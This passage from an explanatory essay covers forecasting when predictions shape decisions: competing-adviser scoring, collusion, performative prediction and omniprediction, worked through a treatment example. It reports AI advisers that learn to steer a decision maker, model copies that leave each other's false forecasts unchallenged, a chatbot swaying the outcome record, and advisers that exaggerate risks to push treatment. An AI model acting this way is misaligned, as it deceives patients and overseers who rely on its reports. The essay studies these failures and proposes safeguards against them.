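Hudson tested the method on small neural networks that forecast the results of eight possible actions, with eight possible outcomes. Eight variables described each situation, and another network, with random settings, determined the true probabilities of the outcomes. A simulated decision maker with random preferences received the forecasts and was more likely to choose actions that looked better. The training deliberately accounted for how each forecast would affect that choice, so a network could learn to steer it.

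A network trained on an ordinary score learned to steer the decision maker. It became the most accurate network on the actions the decision maker took, but its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's utility stopped improving. Networks trained on the zero-sum score kept improving on both measures of accuracy, and the decision maker's utility kept rising.

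In another experiment, Hudson started with a network that had already learned to steer and compared three ways of correcting it. The first trained it as if its forecasts had no influence. The second scored it against an identical copy, which had almost the same effect. The third scored it against a slightly different forecast from the same network, produced by randomly switching off some of its parts. This third method reduced steering faster and further than the other two and gave the decision maker the highest utility. The results changed little when Hudson used the Brier score, averaged the forecasts instead of using the optimistic rule, or had more than two forecasts compete.

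These results show that gradient training can produce the honest behaviour the theorem predicts, at least in a small artificial world. But the competing forecasts came from a single network, so the experiments are weak evidence about separate AI systems with different training data or owners.

### When one forecaster knows more

The theorem makes the strong assumption that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. People usually consult two advisers in the hope that each knows something the other doesn't. When their knowledge is unequal, advisers can again have an incentive to steer the decision.

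Suppose both forecasters know that treatment A has a 60% chance of success. Treatment B has a 55% chance for this patient, but only the first forecaster has seen the genetic test that shows it. The second forecaster gives B 10%, the average for all patients. If both report honestly, the patient takes A and neither forecaster gains. If the first forecaster gives B 61%, the patient takes B, and the first forecaster gains 0.45² − 0.06², or about 0.20. The patient ends up with a slightly worse treatment because the first forecaster can gain only on B, where they know more than the second.

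Hudson leaves the case where forecasters have unequal information to future work, and notes that the slightly different forecasts in the experiments didn't lead to dishonesty. Those differences were random, though, and neither network had more information than the other.

A hospital might also want to find out which of two advisers knows more. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies a decision maker and a rival adviser who each want an observer to judge them better informed than the other. The observer sees what the decision maker chose, how it turned out and what the adviser recommended. The paper considers tests that score each decision and compare the average scores. Some test of this kind can identify who knows more if the two commit to their choices at the same time, but no such test works in general if one of them sees the other's choice first.

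With two options, no test of this kind can both identify the better-informed side and guarantee more than half of the welfare that the best decisions would bring, which is the share that tossing a coin achieves. The decision maker chooses worse during the test because she is trying to win the comparison. If a hospital scored its doctors' decisions against an AI's recommendations to decide whether to replace them with the AI, the doctors could therefore make worse decisions during the trial.

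### Shared mistakes and shared interests

Two AI systems trained on similar data may make the same mistake. If both wrongly believe that A gives a 5% chance of recovery, the patient takes B, both score zero, and no outcome ever reveals the mistake. Rewarding a single adviser for recoveries wouldn't reveal it either. Occasionally choosing A at random would reveal it, which is a reason to accept some randomness even when the advisers are honest.

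Collusion is a different problem. The scores always add up to zero, so two forecasters who share their earnings neither gain nor lose by lying together. If the company that sells B ran both forecasters, it could have each of them say 5% for A without lowering their combined score. Copies of one model might also leave each other's false forecasts unchallenged without any agreement, if each predicted that the other would behave as it did. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) lists collusion and correlation between advisers among the problems that still need solutions.

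The basic results also assume that an adviser cares only about the score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers advisers who have their own preferences about the decision. Boutilier proposes compensating the adviser for whatever she loses when the decision goes against her interests. The decision maker must then know how much she stands to lose, which may be difficult if a chatbot's developer has a private deal with a drug company. The model also covers only events that the decision doesn't affect, so it would suit a diagnosis better than a choice of treatment.

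An AI adviser may influence the record of what happened as well. A chatbot that recommends a treatment might later ask the patient how well it worked, and its earlier reassurance could affect her answer. Della Penna gives a condition under which honest advice still pays:

γ > D + 2Lε

Here γ is how much more the adviser earns by being honest than by lying when the adviser can't influence the record, and D is the adviser's outside interest in the decision. L is the most that a change in the record can alter the pay, and ε measures how far the adviser's own report can shift the record. If γ is 0.3, L is 1 and ε is 0.05, the adviser does better by being honest as long as D is below 0.2. Doubling the pay doubles both γ and L, so the limit rises to 0.4.

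But if ε is 0.2, the right-hand side is at least 0.4 even with no outside interest, and the condition fails. Doubling the pay doesn't help, because it raises both sides equally. The patient would need a record that the chatbot can't influence, such as a blood test or an examination by a doctor who hasn't read its forecast.

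## The objectives compared on one treatment decision

Suppose every patient in a group has a 50% risk of some illness, and a treatment cuts the risk to 10%. The treatment's price and side effects together are as bad for the patient as a 24% chance of the illness. If an illness counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.50 without treatment and 0.10 + 0.24 = 0.34 with it, so these patients should have the treatment.

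The doctors see only the risk that the adviser reports, and they treat when it is at least 30%. This rule is right if the reported risk is the risk without treatment. Treatment removes four-fifths of a patient's risk, so it prevents 0.8r illnesses on average for a patient whose untreated risk is r. When r is 0.3, this benefit equals the treatment's cost of 0.24.

### No single report comes true

Under this rule, if the reported risk is below 30%, the patient goes untreated and her actual risk is 50%. If the reported risk is 30% or more, she is treated and her actual risk is 10%. No report can be accurate, because the actual risk is always 50% or 10%, and reporting either figure produces the other.

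| Report | Patients treated | Actual risk | Brier penalty | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 50% | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 29.9% or 30%, at random | Half | 30% on average | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 30% | All | 10% | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| 50% | All | 10% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | All | 10% | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| "50% untreated, 10% treated" | All | 10% | 0.09 | 0.34 |

A report of 50% is right about untreated patients, but it leads doctors to treat everyone. In a calibration check, only 10% of the "50%" patients turn out to have fallen ill, as expected from the theorem about the cancer model when a forecast prompts an effective treatment. Retraining on these patients makes things worse, because the new report is 10%, so the doctors stop treating and half the patients fall ill. The next report is then 50% again. The average cost over the cycle is 0.42.

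An adviser who wants the best Brier score reports 30%. The penalty is (0.3 − 0.1)² + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.13, and any lower report would leave the patients untreated and raise the penalty to more than 0.29. A report of 30% also gives the best logarithmic score. The patients get the right treatment, but 30% is not their risk with treatment or without it.

They were also lucky. Suppose instead that the risk is 90% without treatment and 50% with it, and that doctors treat patients when the reported risk is 70% or higher. The adviser now scores best by reporting just under 70%. Nobody gets the treatment, 90% of the patients fall ill, and the penalty is again 0.13. Any report that gets the patients treated has a penalty of at least 0.29, because an outcome with a 50% chance is harder to predict than one with a 90% chance.

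In the original example, a forecaster can achieve stability by reporting 29.9% or 30% at random, each half the time, but half the patients then miss a treatment they should have had. Overall, 30% of the patients fall ill, which matches the average report, and no fixed forecast would score noticeably better on the resulting data. Tests that change gradually with the forecast can't distinguish the two reports, as in Perdomo's example of a forecaster who hovers around 50%. An auditor who rounded the forecasts to whole percentages would find a forecast of 30% on every record and 30% of the patients ill.

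Decision calibration would reveal this because it requires the average report to match the actual risk separately among the patients who get each action. The treated patients had an average report of 30% and a risk of 10%. But no single-number report, even a random one, can be decision-calibrated here. Doctors treat only patients with reports of at least 30%, so the average report among treated patients can't match their 10% risk. Untreated patients all have reports below 30%, so their average can't match their 50% risk.

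### One forecast for each action

The adviser can avoid the problem by reporting "50% untreated, 10% treated". Both numbers are correct whatever the doctor does, and she can compare 0.50 with 0.34 to see that she should treat. The forecast for the chosen action also has a lower Brier penalty than any single number. Boeken and colleagues give the familiar example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which projects global temperatures for different scenarios of air pollution.

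The pair of numbers also helps patients who feel differently about the treatment. Treatment lowers the risk by 40 points, so a patient should accept it if its burden on her is below 0.40. Someone who dreads the side effects and puts that burden at 0.45 should decline, since her total expected burden is 0.55 with treatment and 0.50 without.

A doctor who knows that the treatment removes four-fifths of the risk would do equally well with a report of 50% labelled "risk without treatment". Much of the trouble with the single number comes from leaving out that label. But the label isn't enough when the treatment's effect varies between patients in ways the doctor doesn't know, as it did between the slow-growing and fast-growing tumours.

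Retraining no longer causes a cycle. Once everybody gets the treatment, new data confirm the 10% forecast for treated patients but contain nothing about the 50% forecast for untreated patients. This lack of data is also the weakness of these forecasts, since an adviser paid by results could report 90% instead of 50% and nobody would find out.

### Optimising the outcome itself

The adviser could also minimize loss directly instead of aiming for accuracy. Kim and Perdomo worked out a general version of this idea, which they call *performative omniprediction*. Gopalan and others had introduced omniprediction for events that forecasts don't influence. The goal is a single model that can guide good decisions for many different losses, without being retrained when the objective changes.

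Let m(x, a) be the model's probability of the outcome for a patient with features x if she gets decision a. For any loss ℓ, the model suggests a decision rule, which is to choose whichever decision has the lowest expected loss according to m. The model is a performative omnipredictor for a class of losses and a class of rival rules if, for every loss in the class,

actual loss of the suggested rule ≤ actual loss of any rival rule + ε

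Each rule counts the outcomes that it would itself bring about, so this is a form of performative optimality.

In the treatment example, a model that gives 50% without treatment and 10% with it meets the definition. It leads to treatment when the cost is 0.24 and to no treatment when the cost is 0.45. If the decision is instead which multiple of 10% to publish, a model of how doctors respond would lead to publishing 30% under squared error. The losses may even conflict. In one of Kim and Perdomo's examples, one loss rewards preventing an event and another rewards causing it, and the same model must yield the best rule for both.

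They showed that a model qualifies if it can predict the average loss of every rival rule and of every rule that it suggests itself. Suppose these predictions are all within ε of the truth. Then

actual loss of suggested rule ≤ its predicted loss + ε ≤ rival's predicted loss + ε ≤ rival's actual loss + 2ε

This extends the no-regret proof for decision calibration to actions that change the outcome.

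Their algorithm builds the model from a randomised trial:

1. Start with a forecast of 50% for every patient under every decision.
2. Look for a loss and a rule whose predicted and actual average losses differ by at least ε. The rule can be a rival or one that the current model suggests.
3. Adjust the forecasts for the decisions this rule makes by a small step that narrows the gap.
4. Repeat until no gap of that size remains.

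Suppose the loss counts illnesses and ε is 0.1. Under the rule "treat everyone," the predicted illness rate is 50% and the actual rate is 10%. The algorithm lowers the forecast for treated patients by ten percentage points per round, reaching 10% after four rounds. The forecast for untreated patients is already correct. For any loss between 0 and 1, the algorithm takes at most 1/ε² rounds per available decision, or 200 rounds for the two decisions here.

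A variant of another of their examples shows why the algorithm has to check treatment rules as well as averages. Suppose there are two equal-sized groups of patients, and treatment lowers the risk from 70% to 30% in the first and raises it from 30% to 70% in the second. The average of the treated and untreated risks is 50% in each group, and the average risk across the two groups is 50% with or without treatment. A standard logistic regression with one term for the group and one for the treatment would therefore forecast 50% for everybody. But under the rule "treat only the first group", the actual illness rate is 30%, so the algorithm would detect the gap from the forecast and correct the model.

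Kim and Perdomo proved that a reasonably small omnipredictor always exists in their setting, however complicated the real relationship between patients, decisions and outcomes is. The model only has to be good enough for the losses and rules being considered.

### What the guarantee requires

The trial must assign decisions at random so that researchers can estimate the loss of every rule from that one trial, just as they could test the radiotherapy policy. By Kim and Perdomo's formula, with two decisions, about 49,000 patients are enough to estimate 100 losses for each of 1,000 rules to within 0.05, with 95% confidence. For a million rules, the number rises only to about 71,000. Checking the rules that the model suggests takes more data. These rules change from round to round, and the bound on the number of patients grows with 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε², where ε is the allowed error.

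The developer also has to choose the losses before training. Alternatively, the model can cover every loss that depends only on the decision and the outcome if it satisfies a performative version of decision calibration and passes a check on its averages under the rival rules. When there are many actions, full calibration would need an exponential number of checks, as it did with many skin conditions. This alternative avoids that, but the search for a violation may still take exponential time, which isn't a problem with only two treatments.

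A stricter requirement is that decisions may change people's outcomes but not their recorded features. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a hospital that uses a model to offer extra follow-up care to patients at high risk of readmission. A patient who knew this could exaggerate her symptoms to get the care, and the guarantee would no longer apply. The guarantee still holds under some changes in the mix of patients if the developer has allowed for them in advance and each kind of patient responds in the same way as before.

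One person's outcome also must not depend on the forecasts for other people. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that this condition fails when help is scarce. Suppose the hospital can treat only half the group. If every patient gets a report of 50%, half of them still go without treatment, and the average risk is 30%. The effect of a patient's report then depends on how many others got a high one.

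Kim and Perdomo's results also cover only yes-or-no outcomes and a finite list of decisions. The general approach would be hard to test on existing data. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no real-world dataset that records how people responded to different deployed models.

### The case for judging by results

People usually forecast health or schooling outcomes in order to change them. As Perdomo puts it, we predict health outcomes to cure disease. An adviser that meets a statistical standard still fails at this if half its patients miss a useful treatment. In the example, an adviser could be stable with an average loss of 0.42 when 0.34 was achievable, and no check of accuracy over all patients together would have revealed the difference.

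With an omnipredictor, a hospital also doesn't have to settle on one goal for everybody. It can try several values for the cost of treatment and see which patients each would affect. It can add a small reward for accuracy to a loss that otherwise counts only illnesses, so that the adviser publishes 30% instead of 100%. An ordinary performatively optimal model would have to be retrained from scratch for each change.

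### Misleading people for their own good

But for an adviser judged only by patients' losses, every report from 30% to 100% is equally good. Exaggeration becomes strictly better if some doctors are more cautious. Suppose half the doctors treat only at 60% or above. An honest report of 50% then leaves half the patients untreated, for an average loss of 0.42. Any report of at least 60% gets everyone treated and reduces the average loss to 0.34. Overstated advice improved accuracy in much the same way in the Stanford experiments.

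The number is then a recommendation presented as a probability, and it misleads anyone who uses it for another purpose. For example, if the patient who puts the burden of treatment at 0.45 reads "100%" and knows that the treatment removes four-fifths of the risk, she will compare an expected loss of 1 without treatment with 0.65 with it, and accept. Her actual expected loss rises from 0.50 to 0.55.

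Doctors may also stop believing the adviser once they see how few of the patients it rated "100%" fall ill. The basic theory of performative prediction leaves out this loss of trust because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note, it treats people as responding to each model as if it were the first one they had met. An adviser trained to get the best results from today's doctors could therefore learn to exaggerate in a way that would later ruin its influence on them.

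The philosopher Donal Khosrowi makes a related objection, which Fybish and Susnjak summarise. Researchers who try to direct the influence of forecasts to good ends may let values shape their models in ways that make the models less credible. Khosrowi also objects to trying to cancel out the influence, because that can give up benefits.

Using an omnipredictor doesn't require deceiving anyone, since its developer can publish both the probabilities for each treatment and the suggested rule. But the definition guarantees only good decisions, so the probabilities can be false. A model that gave untreated patients a 90% risk would still suggest the right choice to everyone whose treatment cost is below 0.40. Kim and Perdomo's algorithm would detect this particular error if "treat no one" were among the rival rules. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) proves that an ordinary omnipredictor,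 which predicts events that forecasts don't affect, need not be right even on average.

Rewarding an adviser partly for accuracy can reduce its incentive to exaggerate. If the adviser forecasts the outcome of each action separately and is rewarded more when costs are low, Boeken and colleagues' accuracy bonus could be just under the difference between the average costs of treating and not treating, which is 0.16. The bonus gives the adviser a reason to state the 10% honestly, but not the 50%.

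### Who chooses the outcome

Somebody also has to set the burden of treatment at 0.24, although patients differ in how much they mind the side effects. That person may not have the patients' interests at heart. Fybish and Susnjak describe *performative power*, a measure of how far a firm can affect people's behaviour, and warn that a firm with a lot of it can steer people towards outcomes that earn it more. If a clinic profits from each treatment, it could enter a loss that subtracts its fee, and an omnipredictor would find the best rule for the clinic as readily as for the patient. The flexibility that lets a hospital explore its options also lets whoever controls the system choose whose interests it serves.

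These objections are weaker where the goal is uncontroversial. Few people would mind if a hospital used whichever wording of its appointment reminders brought in the most patients. The objections are much stronger where the person affected has to live with the consequences and might have chosen differently.

### What calibration still offers

Calibration is easier to audit than any objective that depends on results. As Gopalan and Hu explain, an auditor can look for calibration errors using only the forecasts and the outcomes. To verify that an adviser achieves the lowest possible loss, she would need to see inside the model, know what its users value and work out what would have happened under a different forecast, or else run a large trial.

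A calibration check also makes it easy to distinguish two problems that can get the same score. A forecast of 50% gets a Brier penalty of 0.25 whether half the patients fall ill or only a tenth do. In the first case the forecast is right about an unpredictable event, and in the second it is 40 points too high.

*Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) notes that calibrated forecasts also serve people with different aims, since nobody would do better in total by acting on the overall average every time. That guarantee assumes people's actions don't change the outcomes, so it doesn't cover cases where they do. Giving a separate forecast for each action restores a similar benefit.

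Suppose three patients put the loss from treatment itself at 0.05, 0.24 and 0.45. Given the correct forecasts of 50% without treatment and 10% with it, the first two will accept and the third will decline, for an average loss of 0.33. The single rule that minimised their average loss would be to treat all three, for an average of about 0.35. Giving patients the forecasts is only slightly better on average, but nobody has to find out what each patient values, and the decision stays with the person who bears the consequences.

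Letting patients choose can also help keep the forecasts accurate. Patients who decline treatment show how often untreated people fall ill, which nobody would learn if everyone were treated. These patients may differ from others in ways that affect their risk, so this evidence is weaker than a trial's.

### Matching the objective to the decision

These are the assumptions and limits of each objective:

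| Objective | What it assumes | What it guarantees | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration of one number | The report doesn't change the outcome | The event happens as often as stated | How well the forecast tells people apart |
| Proper scoring rule | The report doesn't change the outcome | Stating one's true belief scores best | What each error costs the user |
| Decision calibration | The action doesn't change the outcome (in the original version) | People can predict their average cost from each action | Errors that cancel among people who get the same action |
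| Performative stability | People keep responding in the same way | No alternative scores better on the data the forecast produced | What a different forecast would have brought about |
| A forecast for each action | The forecast affects the outcome only through the action | Correct forecasts stay correct whatever people choose | How to check the options nobody takes |
| Optimising outcomes | An agreed loss, and data on how decisions change outcomes | A cost close to that of the best rule considered | Whether the stated probabilities are true |

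For a diagnosis, ordinary calibration and a proper scoring rule work well together, because the scoring rule also rewards telling patients apart. Decision calibration is more useful when there are many possible conditions and only a few treatments. A forecaster can sometimes treat other problems like diagnosis by looking only a short way ahead. Boeken and colleagues mention researchers who limited their Covid forecasts to short periods in which new public health measures were unlikely to make much difference.

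When the action is meant to change the outcome, as with most treatments, the adviser should forecast the result of each option. The hospital can then check calibration separately among treated and untreated patients, ideally in a randomised trial. A score that estimates a patient's risk without treatment is a reasonable substitute if it is labelled that way and the treatment's effect is well known.

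Bank runs and elections differ from the treatment decision because people respond directly to the published number, and there may be no single action on which to condition the forecast. A publisher who aims only for accuracy can then do no better than a fixed point, a forecast that remains accurate after people respond to it. If there are several fixed points, the publisher should choose among them openly, since the choice affects what happens.

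Optimising outcomes suits an institution that is accountable for a goal most people share and has randomised data on how to reach it. If the institution mainly needs to keep some harm below a limit, the method Li and colleagues propose for lenders is less demanding than finding the best possible rule. In either case, the system should present its output as a recommendation. The hospital in the example could recommend treatment to the whole group by default and show each patient the 50% and the 10%, so that anyone who minds the side effects enough can refuse.
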